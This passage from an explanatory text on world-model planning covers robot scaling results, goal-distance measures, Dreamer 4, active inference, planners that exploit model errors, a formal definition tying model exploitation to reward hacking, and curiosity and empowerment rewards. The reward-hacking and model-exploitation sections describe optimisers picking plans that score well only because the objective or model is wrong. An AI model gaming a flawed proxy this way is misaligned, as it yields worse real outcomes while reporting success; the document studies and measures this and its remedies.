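| 1 billion | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 billion | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The evidence that larger models are better at pick and place is much weaker. The largest model succeeded 27% of the time and the smallest 17%, a difference of three attempts out of 30, which could be chance.

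The same tests included π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, but in only 5% of grasping attempts and none of the lifting attempts. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5's training data rarely included the word "lift". A planner that works from a picture doesn't depend on the wording of an instruction, although it can be unclear which details of the picture matter. The two systems also differed in their training and controls, so these tests don't isolate the effect of planning.

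In simulation, the team measured how many arithmetic operations of training each ability required. Moving the gripper through empty space took about $10^{20}$ operations, and moving it while holding an object took about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Getting around an obstacle began to work at about $10^{21}$. Pushing an object towards a target began to work at about $10^{22}$, and only for models with 2 billion parameters or more. This was an easy test, since an attempt counted as a success if the object moved towards the target at all. The $10^{22}$ threshold applies only to simulated pushing. On the real arm, even the smallest model grasped an object in 30% of attempts.

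On the obstacle task, more computation helped only weakly and unreliably until the team changed the training. At first the models practised predicting only two steps from their own predictions, and smaller models often beat larger ones. A model with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion. After the models practised ten steps, performance followed computation much more closely. The prediction error also followed a curve that the team could fit to the smaller models and use to forecast the error of the two largest. The fit suggests that the models are close to their best with the present data and training method, so making them larger may not help much.

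#### Slot-JEPA and the distance to the goal

Better predictions do not help if the distance measure ranks them badly. For example, a parcel might need to move along a row of nine squares to square 9. A measure that compares the predicted and goal pictures square by square counts two mismatches when the parcel is in square 1, because that square should be empty and square 9 should contain the parcel. It also counts two mismatches when the parcel is in square 5, so moving halfway to the goal does not improve the score.

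*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends on how far things have to move. The system divides a scene into "slots", which roughly correspond to objects, and predicts where each will appear. It then computes a penalty for moving each slot from its predicted place to its place in the goal image, based on the squared distance. The parcel's penalty is proportional to 64 from square 1 and 16 from square 5. Because an object can look larger or partly hidden in the goal image, the measure also allows a slot to grow or shrink, with an added penalty.

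Wen and colleagues tested three planners on 108 simulated robot-arm tasks, with up to two goal images per task.

| Planner | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 72.2% | 63.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with the new predictor | 88.9% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| Slot-JEPA | 100.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 86.1% |

The middle row shows the effect of changing only the predictor, so that it draws on relevant earlier moments as well as the most recent ones. The last row also changes how the system describes the scene and measures distance. The first two planners had extra help, since they received the target's true position until the gripper was within 30 centimetres of it.

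Wen and colleagues also tested the objective separately from the model. They calculated each system's score from pictures taken after the robot had moved, so prediction errors could not affect it, and compared the scores with the gripper's real distance from its goal. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.35 and 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1, depending on the camera, and between 0.79 and 0.89 for Slot-JEPA. V-JEPA 2.1's score would therefore have been a poor measure of progress even with a perfect world model.

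Slot-JEPA also did better than other planners in simple two-dimensional mazes, but the distance measure used there accounted for the walls. Some of the advantage therefore came from knowledge of the environment that the designers put into the objective.

### Training a policy inside the model

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train their policy on futures predicted by a world model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. The world model is trained on real experience. Starting from a real situation, the policy then picks actions while the model predicts the latent states and rewards that follow. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to high predicted returns, without having to try each one in the real environment.

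These imagined sequences have to stop somewhere, and the reward may come later. A value function estimates the rest. The return that the policy learns from combines predicted rewards with value estimates:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big], \qquad R_T = v(s_T)$$

Here $T$ is the last imagined step, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the agent relies on the value estimate after one step, and when it is 1, the agent uses all the predicted rewards and applies the value function only at the end.

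A planner can use a value function by adding the discounted value of the last predicted state to a plan's score. Suppose the delivery robot predicts three steps ahead, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The corridor route takes five steps, so it brings no reward within the first three. Without a value function, it would score 0, and the robot would take the short route past the stairs, which scores 4.05. But after three steps in the corridor, the robot is two steps from room B, in a position with a value of 9. The corridor therefore scores $0.9^3 \times 9$, or about 6.56, and the robot chooses it.

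#### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested Dreamer 4, the latest numbered version, in the video game Minecraft. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game itself. First it learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Then it learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items. Finally it improved its policy inside the world model.

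In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially for the items hardest to get.

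During the tests, a fixed list of prompts specified which item the agent should pursue next. People supplied this long-range plan, as they did with the three goal images in *V-JEPA 2*. Human players need about 24,000 actions to find a diamond, and with Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away would keep only about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ of its value.

Hafner and colleagues also kept the objective from affecting the predictions. They gave the current task to the policy and the reward predictor, but not to the part of the network that predicts the world. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, whatever the player does. Similarly, they did not train the world model on the recordings they had selected for successful play, because this could have made its predictions too optimistic.

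### Cost, changing goals and where the objective is stored

Planning takes a lot of computation each time the agent acts. With one graphics card, V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose an action. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per action, or more than an hour to pick up an object and put it down. A policy trained in imagination does most of its computation during training and can then act without searching. That training can take a very large amount of computation, however, especially when the world model generates video. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that some of these models need many rounds of computation for every imagined step.

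The survey also describes how, as the policy changes, it visits situations that were rare in the original data, where the model is least reliable. One system deals with this by running the updated policy and training the model on the recorded results. A planner also depends on an imperfect model, but it gets a new observation before each search.

Planning makes it much easier to change the goal. The dispatcher can replace the photograph of room B with one of the kitchen, and the next search will use it. Without further training, Zhang and colleagues' planner succeeded in 74% of attempts at tasks where the target or the surroundings changed partway through. Dreamer 4 can switch between the 20 tasks it has learned, but a new task would need new rewards and more training.

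This difference comes from where each agent stores its objective. For the planners above, it is in the goal image and the distance measure, which an engineer can inspect or replace. For an agent trained in imagination, it starts out in a reward predictor. *Dream to Remember* (2026), for example, trains a separate classifier for each robot task. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when an imagined state looks like success and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns its value function and policy from these rewards. If an engineer replaces the classifier afterwards, the robot will keep behaving as before until someone retrains its policy.

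An agent can also combine the two approaches by using a learned policy to suggest a first plan and a search to improve it, as in *Fast-JEPA*. Such an agent stores information about its objective in both the policy and the scoring function. If the goal changes to something outside the policy's training, the policy may suggest poor plans, but the search will still score them by the new goal.

### Active inference: the goal as an expected observation

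Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, expresses the goal as a probability distribution over observations. The delivery robot might assign a probability of 0.99 to seeing room B and 0.01 to seeing the foot of the stairs. In the theory, these are called observations the agent expects, but they work as preferences. The robot separately forecasts what it would observe under each plan, and it looks for a plan whose forecast matches its preferences. If it revised its preferences in the same way as its forecasts, it would come to prefer falling after repeated falls.

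The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(o \mid \pi)\,\big\|\,p(o \mid C)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\,\mathcal{H}[\,p(o \mid s)\,]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is a plan, $q(o \mid \pi)$ is the forecast of what the agent will observe under that plan, and $p(o \mid C)$ is the distribution of observations the agent prefers.

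Risk measures the mismatch between the two distributions. For each possible observation, the agent multiplies its forecast probability by the logarithm of the forecast probability divided by the preferred one, then adds up the results. The short route, with its 5% chance of a fall, has a risk of

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.041.$$

The corridor always leads to room B, so its risk is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.010. The robot takes the corridor.

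Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to be on either of two floors. Two otherwise identical corridors each have a sign with the floor number. In the dark corridor, the camera reads the sign correctly half the time, so the ambiguity is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the lit corridor, it reads the sign correctly 99% of the time, so the ambiguity is about 0.06. If the robot has no preference between the floors, the risk is the same for both corridors, so it takes the lit one. The difference in ambiguity, about 0.64, equals the information the robot expects to gain about its floor by taking the lit corridor.

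A planner that only compares the predicted outcome with a goal image has no such reason to read the sign. It would need a separate reward for gathering information, or a planning method that accounts for how knowing the floor would help later. Active inference includes the value of information in the same formula as the goal.

The risk term can also lead to different choices from ordinary reward maximisation. Suppose a third route has a 1% chance of a fall, the same probability that the robot's preferences assign to falling. The route's risk is then zero, so the robot prefers it to the perfectly safe corridor. An agent that used the logarithm of the preferred probability as its reward would choose the corridor, because its expected reward is −0.010, compared with −0.056 for the third route. A designer who wants the robot never to fall must therefore give falling a much smaller probability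 than 1%.

Any reward $r$ can be converted into a preference proportional to $e^{r}$. When each plan has one certain outcome and there is no ambiguity, minimising expected free energy with this preference is the same as maximising reward. With the robot's original rewards of 10 for arriving and −100 for falling, the preference treats arriving as $e^{110}$ times as probable as falling, and the odd preference for a small risk practically disappears.

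The goal-image planners already fit this description. Apart from constants, their sum of absolute differences equals the negative logarithm of a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve) centred on the goal image's latent state. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA predict one outcome per plan and do not model uncertainty in what the camera will see, so calling their goal image a prior preference would not change any action they take.

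## Plans that exploit errors in the model

Suppose a dark poster hangs on the wall between the corridor and room B, and the delivery robot's world model wrongly predicts a gap there that the robot can drive through. The model is accurate everywhere else. The robot's objective is to end up as close as possible to the place shown in the dispatcher's photograph.

| Plan | Predicted distance to goal | Real distance to goal |
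|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 7 | 7 |
| Go through the door | 2 | 2 |
| Drive through the poster | 0 | 6 |

A planner keeps whichever plan scores best, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call it model exploitation when the planner picks a plan for the second reason. Here the robot chooses the door unless its search includes a plan that aims at the poster. If one candidate in a thousand does, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one, and a search of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The longer search is therefore more likely to send the robot into the wall. The cross-entropy method makes the problem worse, because once a plan through the poster is among the elites, the next candidates cluster around it.

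Small errors spread over many plans have a similar effect, known as the optimiser's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers $N$ candidate plans that are about equally good. If the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, the plan with the best score looks better than it is by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. Such errors do little harm if good plans beat bad ones by much more than this. The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, but the cross-entropy method keeps moving towards those with the best scores, so the paper treats the formula as a prediction to test.

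### Longer searches that lose good plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners give up a good plan for a bad one. In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used a released world model, DINO-WM, and the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan from the starting position and compared its predicted cost with its real cost.

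Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. With 60 rounds, it fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling, but the real cost began to rise after round 11. Tian and colleagues also ran 50 candidates from single rounds. At round 10, the difference in real cost between two candidates was about 85% as large as the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44% as large, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

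They repeated the test on other tasks, with two more world models and a second planner, MPPI, which averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that score well. The table shows how many problems a planner solved after at least one round and how many of those it no longer solved after the last round.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
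| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher (jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube (arm moving a cube) | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom (finding a door) | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
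| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The risk depends heavily on the task, since the same model and planner lost half of their solved problems on Wall and none on PushT.

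One remedy is to detect bad plans before running them, but none of the warning scores that Tian and colleagues tried was reliable. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where chance is 50%. The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the plan's predicted end to the nearest training example scored 47% and 46%. No score exceeded 63% on either task. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked right, so the predictions for failing plans looked as realistic as those for successful ones.

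Some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. When the researchers limited actions to the range of that data, the share of solved problems that were lost fell from 52% to 37% on Wall but stayed at 16% on Cube. The plans that still failed combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to compare the planned actions with the movement the model predicts. Suppose a plan tells the robot to drive forward 10 metres, but the predicted latent states look like those of a robot that has moved only 5. A small network, trained on recorded movements, estimates the distance of 5 metres from the predicted states. The planner adds a penalty based on the squared difference, here 25.

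The world models in these tests predict one state for each block of five actions. Five moves of 2 metres lead to the same place as two moves of 5 metres and three pauses, so the network can't recover the individual actions. It estimates only their sum. The planner's new cost is

$$\tilde c = \hat c + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r,$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $r$ is the average squared difference over the blocks. The two values of $\sigma$ are the spreads of $\hat c$ and $r$ among the current candidates, which put them on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

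With the check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. Stopping the search at its best round would have given 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It brought no significant gain where planners had lost few problems, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%. It helped only slightly on Reacher, where the effect of a block of actions is not just the sum of their separate effects.

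Much of the trouble on Wall came from mistakes in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The failing plans used actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% without the check, and the share of solved problems lost fell to 5%. The Wall results may therefore overstate how badly planners exploit models trained on clean data. But the model's prediction error on held-out data had looked normal, so the usual test of a world model would have missed the mistakes.

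The check can also miss other kinds of errors. If the robot drives one metre towards the poster and the model predicts one metre of movement, the actions and the prediction agree, even though the wall is solid.

### Telling a bad search from a bad model

A plan can fail because the planner exploited an error in the model or because the search never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues separated the two cases by taking tasks with a known solution and scoring that solution with the planner's cost function. If the solution scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the problem was in the search. Otherwise, under the model's predictions, some other plan scored at least as well as one that works.

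With DINO-WM, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures on PushT and none of 67 on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On Metaworld, the distance measure ranked successes above failures 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions. A search four times larger raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112. With JEPA-WM on Metaworld, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

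The type of failure also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor at much lower numerical precision and left everything else on PushT unchanged, the share of failures attributed to the model rose from 22% to 91%.

On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were blamed on the search, which seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result. The two findings can both be right if the model rates the known route through the door above the planner's final plan, but rates that final plan above a different good plan that the search found earlier and dropped.

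Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, found that poor searches cause many of the failures in standard benchmarks. They changed only how the planner draws candidates, so that it picked one action per block and repeated it, rather than picking five independent actions. Over 1,188 attempts with three world models, failures fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same models and amount of search.

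The same change backfired with a planner that carries out its single best candidate instead of an average of the elites, reducing its successes on PushT from 52 to 34 out of 96. In a sample of 24 of these tasks, 35% of the planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner. The median real cost was four times the predicted cost. Averaging the elites seems to give some protection because it reduces the influence of any one extreme candidate.

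Other evidence on longer searches is weaker. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) tested 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement on a single planning decision and reported 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16, but every change came from one scene. A stronger search method also does not always exploit the model's errors more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted returns were higher than its actual returns, but a planner that combined gradients with sampling overestimated its returns no more than those that only sampled.

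### A formal definition

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by comparing two rankings of policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in the real environment, which has transition probabilities $T$, and let $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ be the return that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

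The delivery robot's model is exploitable in this sense if it estimates the chance of a fall on the short route at 1% when the true chance is 5%, because the robot then ranks that route above the corridor.

The definition follows the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective while doing worse on the intended one. There, both rankings use the same transition probabilities but different reward functions. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If its stated reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less, so the reward is hackable. If the stated reward counts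 the attic and the bedroom, some choices tie but none are ranked in the wrong order.

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitable reward function, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. For example, if rewards depend only on the action taken and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward function can change the ranking of the policies even though no error in the world model can.

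#### Large and small sets of policies

Suppose the robot passes two junctions on every trip. It slows down at the first with probability $p$ and at the second with probability $q$. The policy's real value is $2p + q$, and the model predicts $p + 2q$. The model correctly predicts that slowing down helps at both junctions. But if $p$ rises by 0.1 and $q$ falls by 0.15, the real value rises by 0.05 while the predicted value falls by 0.2, so the better policy has the lower predicted value.

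The general proof uses the same idea. At any policy, each of the two values has a direction of steepest increase. Unless these directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they coincide throughout even a small region, the algebraic form of the values means that the two rankings agree everywhere. So whenever a set of policies allows small changes to all the action probabilities, the model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or one of the rankings treats all policies as equal. This holds even for sets containing only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always pick the same action in a given state.

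A robot that can only choose between the corridor and the short route cannot make small changes to its plan. If its model wrongly estimates the chance of a fall at 3%, the corridor still ranks first, because the order changes only below about 2.5%.

For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies allows a safe simplification of this kind, meaning a stated reward that ranks the policies differently from the intended one but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs, and shows that world models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has three policies. One earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, so none can be exploited, but none is a safe simplification either.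 Nobody yet knows which finite sets of policies do allow safe simplifications of world models.

#### The safe planning horizon

Small reversals may not matter. The same paper therefore calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if two policies come out in opposite orders and differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both rankings. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the amount of probability that it puts on the wrong outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model is safe in this relaxed sense whenever

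$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\leq\; H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps for an error of 0.01 and 21 steps for an error of 0.0025, so cutting the error to a quarter roughly doubles the safe horizon.

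The guarantee is weak for the delivery robot. Its rewards span 110 points, so a tolerance of 1.1 points corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the model predicts a 1% chance of a fall when the true chance is 5%, then $\delta$ is at least 0.04 and the safe horizon is at most about 1.2 steps. The model is completely wrong about the poster, so there $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon is only $1 + \varepsilon$, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The formula describes the worst case, so a robot that plans further ahead won't necessarily go wrong.

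#### Whether a planner finds the reversal

The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but it doesn't prove that a planner will find it. Skalse and colleagues say the same of their definition, which assumes nothing about the path optimisation takes. The reversal might be tiny or involve policies the search never tries. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robot tasks. DINO-WM is surely not a perfect model of PushT, yet in Tian and colleagues' test the planner lost none of the 46 problems it solved there.

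*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of what the optimiser does. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the stated and true rewards are correlated. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stated reward earns less true reward than the base policy. Tian and colleagues' test is closer to this definition because it runs both the earlier plan and the final one and checks which works.

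### Remedies and what they miss

A common defence is to train several world models and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. Models trained on the same data should agree where the data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors and reached 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. Models can still agree on a wrong answer if they learn from the same wrong position labels.

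Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested what disagreement between predictors detects, using three predictors they trained for DINO-WM on PushT. When they made the simulated floor slippery, the error in predicting the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing only the lighting raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal. The predictors largely ignored the block's previous motion, so none of them could detect that it was now sliding. Under normal conditions, disagreement tracked the error one step ahead with a rank correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by 15 steps. The study covers one task, and its predictors had far less training than the released model.

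Comparing each prediction with what the robot then observed worked better, because the difference between them doubled on the slippery floor. However, the robot gets this warning only after it has acted.

Another defence is to keep plans close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates near the actions of an existing policy, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Jia and colleagues went further and averaged the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose among the same recordings solved at most 87. Without information about where the robot's hand should end up, averaging solved only 13. On Wall it solved 3 of 64, because the recordings pass through the door at different times and their average hits the wall.

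Frequent replanning repairs many bad plans. In Yin and colleagues' two navigation tasks, the standard planner had failed in 179 of 600 attempts after its first plan, but in only 33 after its third. On PushT, with one of the models, two further plans reduced failures only from 23 to 19 out of 150. Replanning helps when a new observation corrects the mistake. If the model still predicts a gap when the robot is right in front of the poster, the next plan will aim for the gap again. Replanning also can't undo damage that has already happened, such as a robot's fall down the stairs.

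Policies trained inside a world model can exploit it as well. In *PlayWorld* (2026), some robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high predicted rewards, although training in an imperfect model could still bring real improvements. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) ran such policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the recorded results. For a humanoid robot learning to lift a box, they did this seven times, which supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. This method corrects the errors that a policy actually exploits, but it requires running the bad policies first. That is acceptable when the failures are minor, such as bumping into a poster, but not when the robot could fall down the stairs.

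## Motivation computed from the agent's own knowledge

Retraining a world model on failed plans corrects only the errors that those plans reveal. An agent can also look for gaps in its model before anyone gives it a task, if it is rewarded for looking. Intrinsic motivation provides such a reward, computed from the agent's own knowledge or abilities. Keller and colleagues sort the main versions into three families: curiosity, which depends on what the agent can predict; novelty (which they call "entropy"), which depends on where it has been; and control ("competency"), which depends on what it can reliably bring about.

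### Curiosity

Suppose the delivery robot brakes on carpet for the first time. Its world model predicts that it will slide 10 centimetres, and it slides 4. The oldest form of curiosity, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards the robot for the size of the error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $s_{t+1}$ the real one. Here the reward is 6. If training on this experience changes the prediction from 10 to 7, the error falls to 3. Learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in the same year, rewards the improvement, also 3 in this case:

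$$r_t = \lVert \hat s^{\,\text{old}}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert - \lVert \hat s^{\,\text{new}}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

A third version trains $N$ models and rewards their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat s^{(i)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

If three models predict slides of 10, 7 and 4 centimetres, the reward is 6. This reward does not depend on the real outcome, so the robot can calculate it before braking and plan towards places where its models disagree. Cautious planners penalise disagreement instead.

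### Novelty

Novelty methods reward the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A common measure is the distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the earlier ones:

$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s^{(k)}) \rVert,$$

where $\phi$ turns a state into a list of numbers. A robot that has spent all day in the corridor gets a small reward there and a large one in the kitchen, even if its model already predicts the kitchen perfectly.

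Random network distillation measures novelty as a prediction error. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to predict its outputs. The second network's error is high for unfamiliar inputs and falls with each visit. Never Give Up multiplies this long-term novelty by a short-term measure that compares the current state with others from the same episode. Keller and colleagues count both methods as curiosity because they involve a prediction, although neither predicts the result of an action.

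### Control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. At a junction, the delivery robot's four moves lead to four different places, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In an alcove, three of the moves run it into walls and leave it where it was, while the fourth takes it out, so it has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. When it is lying on its side at the foot of the stairs, all four moves have the same outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

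Having several possible outcomes is not enough to give the robot empowerment. If the junction were so slippery that every move led to each of the four places with equal probability, the robot's empowerment would be zero.

Skill discovery applies the idea to whole patterns of behaviour. In the method called DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), the agent receives a randomly chosen skill number $w$, and a classifier tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The reward is

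$$r_t = \log_2 q(w \mid s_t) - \log_2 p(w),$$

where $q$ is the classifier's probability for the right skill and $p$ is the chance of drawing it. With four equally likely skills, the reward is about 1.85 bits if the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and zero if it can only guess. The robot might end up going to a different room for each number. Which rooms it goes to, and whether anyone needs a parcel there, makes no difference to the reward.

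### The noisy television

If a television in the corridor shows random static, no model can predict the next picture, so a robot rewarded for prediction error can collect reward for as long as it stays in front of the screen.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the damage in a simulated grid of 900 cells. Half the cells each show a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn. The other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moves for 35,000 steps while its model learns to predict the pattern in each cell. The table gives the final error on the learnable half.

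| What earns reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error above an estimated noise level (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicted a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of $0.5\sqrt{200}$, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable cells. Random moves did well partly because the grid has no walls, so an agent moving at random soon drifts into the learnable half.

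Rewarding learning progress did worse than random moves in this test, although it should avoid the trap because predictions of static never improve. Bhaskara and Wang blame the measurement of progress, which is very noisy because it uses only a single picture, before and after a single training step. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much error would remain after training, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. An agent using this method spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves.

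They did not test disagreement. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a write-up of a research seminar, Hadi explains that it should work because all the models eventually predict the same average for the static, so their disagreement falls to zero. However, Khan and Šiljak's predictors agreed more than usual on the slippery floor, where they were all wrong, so a robot looking for disagreement would have had little reason to go there.

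Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which would hold a curious agent's attention forever. Its method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, describes each observation by features that help to infer which action the agent took. These features exclude the leaves and static, which don't help to infer the action.

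This fails once the agent has a remote control. The agent can decide when the picture changes, though not what appears, and the change reveals which button it pressed. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough time some agents still learned to collect the maze's reward consistently.

Novelty depends on what counts as a state. A novelty-seeking robot will stay in front of a television showing static if each picture on the screen counts as a new state. If the state is the robot's position instead, the spot in front of the television soon becomes familiar.

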